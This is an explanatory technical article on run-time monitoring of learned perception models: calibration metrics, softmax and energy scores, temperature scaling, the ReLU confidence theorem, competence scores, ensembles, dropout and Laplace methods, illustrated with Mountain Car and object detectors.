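# Confidence monitoring and parameter sampling for detecting when a learned perception model no longer holds

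## What it means for a learned perception model to stop holding

A learned perception model is a neural network that turns camera images or other sensor data into the quantities a machine needs to act, such as a car's position in its lane or the distance to a runway. Engineers train the network on examples, test it on more examples from the same source, and then use it in surroundings that may differ from both. Run-time monitoring checks, while the machine operates, whether the network still fits those surroundings. If it does not, the machine can switch to a simpler controller, stop, or ask a person to take over.

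Two kinds of run-time check address this problem. Confidence monitoring keeps a running estimate of the probability that some stated assumption holds. Parameter sampling draws many possible values for an unknown quantity and computes what each would imply for the data at hand. Both require first defining what has stopped holding when "the model" stops holding.

### The perception loop

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, describe such a machine as a loop of four steps. A camera produces an image, which depends on the true state of the machine and on its surroundings. The network estimates the state from the image. A controller chooses an action on the strength of the estimate, and the action changes the state, from which the camera produces the next image. At time step $t$:

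$$o_t = g(s_t, e_t), \qquad \hat{s}_t = h(o_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(\hat{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the true state at time $t$, $e_t$ the surroundings (drawn at random from an environment $E$), $o_t$ the image, $\hat{s}_t$ the estimate and $u_t$ the action. The engineers know the controller $\pi$ and the laws of motion $f$. The uncertainty is in image formation, $g$, and in the network, $h$.

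Because the steps form a loop, an error in one estimate affects later images. A wrong estimate leads to a wrong action, which takes the machine somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, and the next image is taken from there. So a network can score well on a fixed set of test images and still do badly once its own mistakes affect which images come next.

Mountain Car, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), is small enough to show all of this. A car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it must first back up the left-hand slope to gather speed. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give the motion as

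$$p_{k+1} = p_k + v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + 0.0015\,u_k - 0.0025\cos(3p_k)$$

where the position $p$ runs from −1.2 to 0.6, the velocity $v$ from −0.07 to 0.07 and the thrust $u$ from −1 to 1. Take the point $p = 0$, part of the way up the right-hand hill. The cosine there is 1, so gravity removes 0.0025 from the velocity at each step while full thrust restores only 0.0015. The car slows down whatever the controller does, and it gets over the top only if it arrived with speed to spare. That takes well-timed thrust, which in turn takes a fair idea of where the car is.

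In the image-based version, a network estimates the car's position. Geng and colleagues use one that reads a greyscale picture of 400 by 600 pixels. Peper and colleagues took a similar estimator from *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) and added random noise to the pictures. For a car at −0.46, they show one picture at each of four noise levels. The position error is 0.01 with no noise, then 0.25, 0.46 and 0.58 as the noise grows, on a track only 1.8 units long.

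Some versions of Mountain Car have no camera. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) computes noisy measurements from a formula, and *ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) uses observed positions directly. Results from these two versions are relevant to whether a monitor can notice a bad model, but they provide little evidence about perception from images.

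### Two things called "the model"

Two models are involved, the trained network, with its weights and millions of possible input images, and the verification model. The verification model is a mathematical description of the perception, control and surroundings, used to compute a safety guarantee.

The verification model exists because proving that the car reaches the top means following every state the car could get into, and nobody has a workable equation for every picture the camera could produce. Geng and colleagues therefore replace the camera and the network with a simpler assumption, that the estimate equals the true position plus an error that stays within a certain bound. They calculate the bound from recorded runs using conformal prediction, a statistical method that picks a limit a new run will respect with a chosen probability, here 95%, provided the new run comes from the same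 source as the recorded ones. Peper and colleagues also leave the network's weights out of their model, but they divide the track and the velocities into small cells and give each cell a range for the probability of each size of error.

A perception model's inputs can stop resembling its training data while its error bounds still hold, and the reverse can also happen. Geng and colleagues trained their network on pictures at nine levels of contrast, then blurred the pictures in the runs they used for verification. The blurred pictures differed from the training data, and the network's errors became large at some positions and small at others. But the error bounds also came from blurred runs, and with the track divided into seven regions, 95.2% of 2,000 fresh test runs stayed inside them. An alarm that compares pictures with the training set could reasonably have gone off even though the guarantee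 still held.

The reverse case can occur without a bad picture. Ruchkin and colleagues varied the steepness of the hill, so that the gravity term was sometimes 0.0035 instead of 0.0025, and their proof covered only the gentler slope. On the steeper slope, the car could fall short of the top even if the network reported its position perfectly. In a second study, they simulated an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, with a 33% chance that a fin would jam and limit its turns. A jammed fin makes the equations of motion in the proof wrong, though it may not affect the sonar readings.

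A machine can stay safe after either failure, but the guarantee no longer gives a reason to expect it to. Ruchkin and colleagues found that when the assumptions behind the proof failed, the car still reached the top in time in 18% of cases, and the underwater vehicle stayed within range of its pipe in 6%.

### Shifts, and the missing answer key

Data are in-distribution when they come from the same distribution as the data behind the model, and out-of-distribution when they come from another. A distribution shift is a difference between the two. In a survey, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, sort the threats by what has changed in the input:

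- Covariate shift changes how the image looks and leaves its content alone. Sensor noise, fog and dusk belong here, as does the blur in Mountain Car.
- Semantic shift brings a familiar category in an unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the training pictures date from summer.
- Novelty lies outside every category the network has. If the training labels include no dogs, the network has no right answer to give when a dog crosses the road.
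- Adversarial inputs are deliberate, like black lines that somebody paints on a road so that the network takes them for a lane marking.

The distinctions matter in practice, because a backup sensor or a noise filter can help against covariate shift and does nothing about winter coats.

Statisticians also describe label shift and concept shift, which are defined in terms of the correct answers rather than the images. Under label shift, the true states occur in different proportions. Perception errors in Mountain Car depend on position, so a controller that keeps the car longer on a stretch of track where the model is less accurate raises the average error, even though each position looks the same as before. Under concept shift, the correct answer for the same image changes. If the rest of the system started measuring position from a new zero point, every image would need a new number, and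 a monitor that looked only at images could not detect the change.

A harmful shift makes the model perform worse, but many shifts don't. For example, a picture at a contrast between two of the nine training levels would be new to the Mountain Car network but probably harmless. Ferreira and colleagues point out that out-of-distribution data can be harmless and in-distribution data can be unsafe. The best classifier they cite for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was right about 91% of the time, so it made roughly one error in eleven without any shift. They would rather judge a monitor by how well it catches wrong predictions than by how well it spots unfamiliar inputs. That criterion seems right for the network, but the verification model needs a different one, because a wrong prediction doesn't threaten a proof that already allows for it.

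A perception model's estimates usually can't be checked against the truth at run time, because the truth isn't available. A car, for example, uses a network to estimate its position because it doesn't already know it. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) therefore describes monitoring as a task done after deployment, without true labels. A second sensor sometimes provides a partial substitute. The paper describes a system that finds the edges of the road with lidar, which measures distance by laser, and uses them to assess the camera network's outline of the road.

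A monitor usually has to rely on indirect signs that the model no longer holds, and engineers can measure its reliability only on recorded runs for which they have ground truth. Those measurements apply to new surroundings only as far as the new surroundings resemble the recorded ones, and that resemblance is uncertain.

### Scoring a monitor

A confidence monitor, as Ruchkin and colleagues define it, takes the observations so far and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that an assumption holds. Calibration is agreement between such numbers and what happens: among all the cases where the monitor outputs 80%, the assumption should hold in 80%. The usual measure of disagreement is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts $N$ outputs into $K$ bins by size, takes the gap in each bin $B_k$ between the average confidence, conf, and the fraction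 of cases in which the assumption held, occ, and averages the gaps with the fuller bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{occ}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

Suppose a monitor produces 100 outputs. Sixty of them average 0.9, and the assumption held in 48 of those cases, or 80%. The other forty average 0.3, and it held in 14, or 35%. The gaps between average confidence and observed frequency are 0.10 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence as equally bad. Because overconfidence is the dangerous kind of error in a safety-critical system, Ruchkin and colleagues add a conservative calibration error, which is the largest gap on the overconfident side, 0.10 in this example.

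A monitor can also have a low ECE without distinguishing cases where the assumption holds from cases where it fails. The assumption held in 62 of the 100 cases, so a monitor that always outputs 0.62 has an ECE of zero.

To act on a confidence score, an engineer has to set a threshold below which the monitor raises an alarm. A false alarm is one raised while the model still holds, and a missed alarm is a failure to raise one when the model no longer holds. Suppose the model holds in 900 stretches of driving and fails in 100. If the monitor raises an alarm in 45 of the 900 and misses 20 of the 100, its false-alarm rate is 5% and its missed-alarm rate is 20%. Of its 125 alarms, 36% are false. If failures are rarer, at 100 in 10,000 stretches, the same two rates produce 495 false alarms and 80 true ones, so 86% of the alarms are false.

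Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the model holds scores higher than a randomly chosen case in which it fails, with ties counting half. Suppose three cases in which the model holds score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two in which it fails score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs, only 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but ruin the calibration, so careful studies report both.

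All these numbers depend on which event the monitor is supposed to predict. One monitor in the Mountain Car study by Ruchkin and colleagues estimated whether the starting position and the sensor noise lay in the region that the proof covered. It had an ECE of 0.021 and an AUROC of 0.987 for that event, but an ECE of 0.285 and an AUROC of 0.699 for whether the car reached the top within 110 steps. The monitor had no information about the steepness of the hill, which could also keep the car from reaching the top. One way to address this is to combine several monitors.

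### Confidence monitoring and parameter sampling

In their review of earlier work, Peper and colleagues name confidence monitoring and parameter sampling as the ways to determine at run time whether a model is valid. They cite one paper for each, and the one for parameter sampling is *ModelGuard*. This division is useful but doesn't cover the whole field. Rahman and colleagues also cover monitors that learn from past failures and monitors that look for contradictions between sensors or between successive frames. Peper and colleagues' own Bayesian validation method works offline, on data already gathered in the new surroundings.

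"Parameter sampling" can refer to sampling at least three different things. Some researchers sample the weights of the network, for instance by training several networks separately (an ensemble) or by switching off random parts of one network on each pass (Monte Carlo dropout). They do this to check whether other networks that fit the training data about equally well would give the same answer for a given image. Carpenter and colleagues sample the unknown quantities of a model, which in their Mountain Car example are the car's position and velocity, and check whether any values let the model reproduce the recorded trace to within a set error. Peper and colleagues sample the error rates of the perception component to estimate how probable it is, given new data, that the true rates lie within the ranges the safety proof assumes.

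The three also need different data. Sampling weights needs only a single image, while Carpenter and colleagues need a short trace of inputs and outputs. Measuring error rates requires a batch of estimates paired with true positions, which a car in ordinary use does not have.

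## Confidence from a single network's output

The confidence scores that need the least extra computation use numbers a perception network already produces. They suit networks that choose among categories, such as a road sign classifier. The Mountain Car estimator outputs only a position, such as −0.46, which doesn't show how large the error might be. For a network like that, an engineer has to add a second output or a separate monitor.

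### From logits to a score

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, its logit, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes and logits (2, 1), $e^2$ is 7.39 and $e^1$ is 2.72, so the softmax outputs are 0.73 and 0.27. The larger output, the maximum softmax probability, is the usual confidence score.

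Entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, uses all the outputs and is higher when the network is less certain. Here it is 0.58, on a scale from 0 (all probability on one class) to 0.69 (a tie). With more than two classes, outputs with the same maximum can have different entropies. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have a maximum of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

Both scores depend only on the differences between logits. As *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) points out, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the class probabilities alone but changes a third score, the energy:

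$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

The constant $T$ is usually 1. Logits of (2, 1) and (12, 11) both give a softmax confidence of 0.73, but their energies are −2.31 and −12.31. Lower energy is supposed to mean a more familiar input.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed replacing softmax confidence with the energy. At $T = 1$, the logarithm of the maximum probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. For example, an energy of −2.31 and a largest logit of 2 add up to −0.31, the logarithm of 0.73. Familiar images tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit, so the two partly cancel in the softmax score. In the paper's example, a classifier of everyday objects gave a familiar photograph a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

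The softmax score missed 51% of unfamiliar images across six sets, and the energy score missed 33%, with the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 5% of familiar images. The average AUROC was only slightly higher for energy than for softmax (0.919 versus 0.909), and on pictures of textures it was lower (0.852 versus 0.885).

The standard training loss depends only on the softmax outputs, so it doesn't fix the common level of the logits, which the energy depends on. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that training pushes the energy down on the training data. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) ties the energy to the input density that the model implies, which may not match how often such images really occur. *TriScore* (2026) adds that the raw energy can mix evidence about the image with a standing bias toward certain classes, and subtracts the average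 logits of familiar data to remove that bias. The best score may also depend on the network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), softmax confidence worked best for one architecture, the energy for another and the largest logit for a third.

### What a detector's score covers

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class label and a score. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) defines the score as the probability that the box contains any object multiplied by the probability of the class. A box with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would score 0.72. An engineer sets a threshold, and the detector reports only the boxes that score above it.

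The score describes an individual box rather than the whole scene. Calibrating it means comparing it with how often boxes match a real object. Whether a box matches depends on its overlap with the object's true outline, usually measured as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A box with an overlap of 0.6 counts as a match at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) notes that a detector's calibration therefore depends on the threshold.

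An object that the detector never proposed has no confidence score. If three pedestrians are crossing and the detector draws boxes around only two of them, both at 0.95, the average score is still 0.95 despite the missed pedestrian. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) therefore calibrates against precision, the share of reported boxes that are right, rather than recall, the share of real objects found.

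How often this happens varies. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) breaks down 15,215 drones that a detector missed in recordings from an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. In 67.6% of cases the detector had found the drone but scored it below the threshold of 0.25. In another 21.7% the box overlapped the drone too little, and in 8.7% a step that deletes duplicate boxes had removed the box. The remaining 302 drones, or 2.0%, had no overlapping box at any stored score. A lower threshold would have recovered many of the missed drones, but not those 302, and it would have produced more false boxes. These figures come from one detector on its own test data, and fog or a new type of drone could change the proportions.

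### Temperature scaling

Softmax outputs are often too high when read as probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) traces part of the problem to training. Once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax. A temperature above 1 brings the outputs closer together. At $T = 2$, logits of (2, 1) become (1, 0.5), and the confidence drops from 0.73 to 0.62. The weights stay fixed, and an optimizer chooses $T$ on $n$ labelled images that the network did not train on, by minimizing

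$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_{i,k}/T}}$$

where $y_i$ is the correct class of image $i$. Suppose there are two classes and 100 such images, each with logits 2.2 apart, which gives a confidence of 0.90. If the network is right on 75 of them, the best temperature is 2, because it halves the gap to 1.1 and brings the confidence down to 0.75.

Temperature scaling works well on data similar to the data used to fit it. For a 110-layer network on a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues cut the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. But they assume that the training, validation and test data all come from one distribution, so a temperature fitted on old data is not guaranteed to work on new data. In the example above, suppose fog arrives and the network is right on only 55 images in 100, with logits still 2.2 apart.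 The monitor still reports 0.75, because the formula depends only on the logits and the fitted temperature.

As Mattei and Loureiro (2026) stress in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, temperature scaling also never changes which class ranks first, so it can't correct a wrong prediction. They describe a failure that can occur even without a shift. If the network makes no mistakes on the calibration images, perhaps because there are too few of them, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the fitted network gives its top class a probability of essentially 1 on every image. Requiring $T$ to be at least 1 prevents this.

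Good calibration on familiar data may even conflict with caution elsewhere. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, consider a classifier that has only one observation, which belongs to class 1. An estimate that follows the observed frequency gives class 1 a probability of 100%. An estimate that starts by treating every probability as equally plausible gives two thirds. The second estimate is biased toward 50%, but it seems safer where data are scarce. In the paper's tests on three artificial datasets, all the methods were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the four based on deep learning consistently became less certain away from the data.

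### Why confidence can grow far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that one large family of networks gives high confidence on inputs far from the training data because of how the networks are built. Units in these networks apply the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

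Each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$, where $f(x)$ is the list of logits, $V$ a matrix and $a$ a list of constants. The on-off patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, each with its own $V$ and $a$. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The inputs $\alpha x$ lie along a ray from the origin, which crosses a finite number of boundaries and then stays in one region for good. From there on, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $r$ is

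$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_r(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_r)\cdot x + (a_k - a_r)$$

where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. The gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the softmax turns a growing gap into a probability approaching 1. Leaving the constants aside, logits of (2, 1) give a confidence of 0.73. Five times those logits, (10, 5), give 0.993, and ten times give 0.99995. The input has only moved further from anything in the training data.

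A fixed temperature only delays the effect. With $T = 5$, the logits (10, 5) give a confidence of 0.73 again, but multiplying the input by another factor of five raises it to 0.993. The energy can fail in the same way: it is −2.31 for (2, 1) and −10.01 for (10, 5), so the remote input looks more familiar. This happens whenever the top logit rises along the ray. If every logit falls, the energy rises and an alarm based on it can work.

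The theorem requires the network to be piecewise linear, which covers ReLU and leaky ReLU units with the usual convolutions, pooling and skip connections, but not smooth activation functions or the attention layers of transformers. No region's matrix $V$ may have two identical rows, since two classes could then stay tied forever. Hein and colleagues consider that condition very weak for a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every direction, except those along which the gap doesn't grow. The inputs must also be able to grow without limit.

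Images don't meet the last condition. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so scaling can only double a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 before it is pure white, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply. Most realistic shifts also don't follow a ray. Fog blends every pixel with pale grey, and a pedestrian's winter coat changes only some pixels. Confidence may go up or down on such pictures, and only a test can show which. The theorem does establish that nothing in an ordinary ReLU network forces confidence down as inputs become stranger.

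Other designs force confidence down far from the training data. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, which adds up bell-shaped responses around the training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from those examples because every response fades to zero. For ordinary networks, they also train on noise images and penalize high confidence on them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra output class designed to outweigh the real classes far from the data.

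### Learned competence scores

A monitor can also look at more than the output. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, estimate a classifier's competence, the probability that its prediction is right for a given image. They multiply the softmax probability of the predicted class by an estimate of the probability that the image is in-distribution. The second factor comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder has practised only on the classifier's training images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. With $\ell$ for the rebuilding error, the score is

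$$\hat\rho = \hat p_{\hat c}\,\sum_{c} \hat p_c\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ell - 2\mu_c}{\sigma_c} - z\right)\right]$$

Here $\hat p_c$ is the softmax probability of class $c$, $\hat c$ is the predicted class, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the error on held-out images of class $c$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose every class has a mean error of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, $z$ is 0, and the softmax confidence is 0.95. An image with a typical error of 0.10 has a score of 0.95. At an error of 0.22, the bracketed term falls to 0.16 and the score to 0.15.

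Pohland and Tomlin choose $z$ so that the average score on held-out images equals the classifier's accuracy on those images. Like a temperature, $z$ is fitted to familiar data.

The score was tested on three sets of images, each containing something absent from the training images: astronauts and structures on a simulated moon, a 20 km/h limit among German speed signs, and a pavilion in a park. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct predictions on familiar images from wrong ones and from predictions on unfamiliar images.

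| Images | Correct predictions against | Softmax | Temperature scaling | Energy | PaRCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | wrong predictions | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Moon | unfamiliar images | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Speed signs | wrong predictions | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Speed signs | unfamiliar images | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Park | wrong predictions | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
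| Park | unfamiliar images | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

On the lunar and park data, PaRCE is far better at detecting unfamiliar scenes but worse at detecting ordinary mistakes. It gives no improvement on the speed signs, perhaps because a 20 km/h sign looks so much like the others that the autoencoder can reconstruct it. Temperature scaling on the park data made the score much better at detecting mistakes but worse at detecting unfamiliar scenes.

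Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, train a small network to predict whether an object detector has missed any object in a frame, using averages from four of the detector's internal layers. In all four combinations of detector and driving dataset, its AUROC was higher than that of a monitor built on the detector's output scores. With DETR, a transformer-based detector, the AUROC was 0.912 against 0.854 on KITTI and 0.805 against 0.798 on BDD100K. At the thresholds they used, however, the new monitor missed 21% of the faulty frames on KITTI, against 18% for the output scores, and 13% on BDD100K, against 42%. The large drop on BDD100K is probably due in part to a threshold that raises more alarms, since the AUROC barely changed.

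*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares a detector's internal features with those of a second network, the general-purpose vision model DINO. Its monitor turns each set of features into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. Training makes the angle small when the detector has found every person in the picture and large when it has missed one. Two random lists of that length are nearly perpendicular, so an input from which neither network extracts meaningful features should produce a warning by default.

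With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% over all images. The monitor raises this share only by rejecting images, which the machine must then handle some other way. A monitor trained on past failures also depends on new failures resembling them. With the same threshold on drawings, paintings, bad-weather photographs and three other kinds of altered image, the detector found an average of 34.2% of the people in the accepted images.

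### What a low score can mean

An image can get a low confidence score because it is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar to the network. If a branch hides half of a speed sign, the visible part may fit both 30 and 80, and an image taken closer to the sign will probably show which is correct. If the sign is unfamiliar, like the 20 km/h sign, a closer image may not help.

A low confidence score can also mean that the image is hard but the network still gets it right. If the scores are calibrated, the network is right on 60% of the images it scores at 0.6, so an engineer who treats all of those predictions as wrong will raise a false alarm on most of them.

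A single score can't distinguish between different reasons for low confidence. Logits of (1, 1) and (10, 10) both give a softmax confidence of 0.5, though the network has found little support for either class in the first image and strong support for both in the second. Their energies are different, at −1.69 and −10.69, which helps to the extent that the overall level of the logits is meaningful. PaRCE multiplies the class probability by the probability that the image is familiar. It gives 0.5 for a familiar image with a class probability of 0.5, and also for an image with a class probability of 1 and an even chance of being familiar, so it is worth recording the two factors separately. The product is also a lower bound on competence, because it leaves out the chance that the network classifies an unfamiliar image correctly. For example, an overturned truck would score low even if the network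 recognized it as a truck.

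## Sampling the network's weights

Weight sampling compares the outputs of networks that fit the training data about equally well. If their outputs for an image disagree, the training data probably did not determine the correct one. The spread of the outputs also serves as a confidence score for networks that do not produce one, such as the Mountain Car estimator.

Bayesian statistics turns this idea into a calculation. It starts with a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ before any data, and combines it with the training data $D$ to get the posterior $p(w \mid D)$, which favours weights that fit the data. The prediction for a new image $x$ is an average over the posterior. In practice, that means an average over $S$ sampled sets of weights:

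$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

Drawing the samples is the hard part. *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation* (2026) still describes the exact posterior of a modern network as computationally intractable, so every practical method approximates it.

### Disagreement and ambiguity

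The entropy of the averaged prediction has two parts. If $p_s$ is the list of class probabilities from sample $s$, then

$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_s p_s\right) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s H(p_s) + I$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information between the correct class and the weights: how much one would expect to learn about the weights from being told the correct class. It is zero when all the samples give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Three cases with two samples each show how the split works:

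| Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average, so a monitor that uses only the averaged output can't tell them apart. In the top row, each network is fairly confident but they contradict each other, as they might on an unfamiliar road sign. In the middle row, both networks are unsure because the image is ambiguous, like a speed sign half hidden by a branch. Researchers call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic and uncertainty from ambiguous images aleatoric.

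In the bottom row, the networks agree on class 1. The mutual information is zero whether or not class 1 is correct, because the calculation doesn't use the correct answer.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each step, to stop the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

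1. Draw a random 0 or 1 for every unit in the layers that use dropout.
2. Run the image through the network with the zeroed units switched off.
3. Repeat this $T$ times with fresh draws.
4. Use the average output as the prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty.

Switching off a unit removes its column from the next layer's weight matrix. Each pass therefore uses a different matrix, $W = M\,\text{diag}(z)$, where $M$ holds the trained weights and $z$ is the list of zeros and ones. Gal and Ghahramani proved that ordinary dropout training fits this random matrix to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. Engineers can use the method on any network already trained with dropout.

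"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" describes a test in which a handwritten 1 was rotated step by step through 12 pictures and each picture was run through the network 100 times. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For pictures in the middle of the sequence, the softmax output varied from pass to pass across almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so a single pass could have produced a high score for 5. Some of the paper's plots used 1,000 passes, but 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

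Dropout is a crude approximation to the posterior over the weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) points out that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, but engineers often fix the dropout rate in advance. At a rate of 0.5, each unit is off half the time whether the network trained on a thousand images or a million. The spread of the predictions can shrink with more data only if training changes the weights to compensate.

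*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) reports that dropout often underestimates epistemic uncertainty and is sensitive to the dropout rate and the architecture. On a noisy sine curve, even the best dropout configuration did not become less certain outside the range of the training data, apart from one peak in uncertainty in the middle.

### Deep ensembles

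Lakshminarayanan and colleagues build a deep ensemble by training several networks, each with different random starting weights and a different random ordering of the training data, and averaging their predictions. They recommend five networks. Each one trains on the full dataset because training on random resamples, which each contain only about 63% of the distinct examples, made the results worse.

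On ImageNet, a single network had an error rate of 22.2%, an ensemble of five had 19.1% and an ensemble of ten had 18.7%, so most of the improvement came from the first five. To measure disagreement, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add up how far each network's probabilities diverge from the ensemble average. With the divergence they use, that sum equals the mutual information multiplied by the number of networks.

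For a network that estimates a number, they add a second output for the variance of its own error. If network $m$ gives an estimate $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\mu_*$ is the average estimate, the variance of the combined prediction is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2$$

Suppose two networks estimate the Mountain Car's position as −0.50 and −0.42, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. Their average estimate is −0.46. The combined variance is 0.0025, of which 0.0009 comes from the networks' own variances and 0.0016 from their disagreement, so the combined standard deviation is 0.05. Disagreement alone can serve as a score, but on a small test curve it described the uncertainty less well than disagreement combined with learned variances.

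Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. As they added networks, the ensemble's entropy on the letters rose much faster than that of Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of passes. Dropout still gave some letters an entropy close to zero.

### Laplace approximations and last layers

A Laplace approximation starts from one trained network. The posterior has a peak at the trained weights $w^*$, and the method replaces it with a Gaussian distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there:

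$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\!\left(w^*, H^{-1}\right)$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. Where the curvature is high, a small change in the weight makes the fit much worse, so the Gaussian is narrow. A single weight with a curvature of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1. A weight that doesn't affect the network's output for any training image gets all its curvature from the prior, so if the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the weight does too.

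For a million weights, $H$ has a trillion entries, so engineers simplify the matrix or apply the method to the last layer only. A Bayesian last layer treats the rest of the network, called the backbone, as fixed. The backbone turns an image into a list of features $\phi$, and each logit is a weighted sum of them, $z_k = w_k \cdot \phi$. If $w_k$ has covariance $\Sigma$, the logit's variance is $\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi$, which can be computed without sampling.

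Suppose there are two features, the second of which was zero on every training image, and their weights have variances of 0.01 and 1. A familiar image with features (2, 0) gives a logit variance of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2. An image with features (2, 1) gives a variance of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 1.02, so the score responds to the new feature. But if the backbone also maps an unfamiliar image to (2, 0), the standard deviation is again 0.2. Researchers call this feature collapse, and no method that works only on the last layer can detect it.

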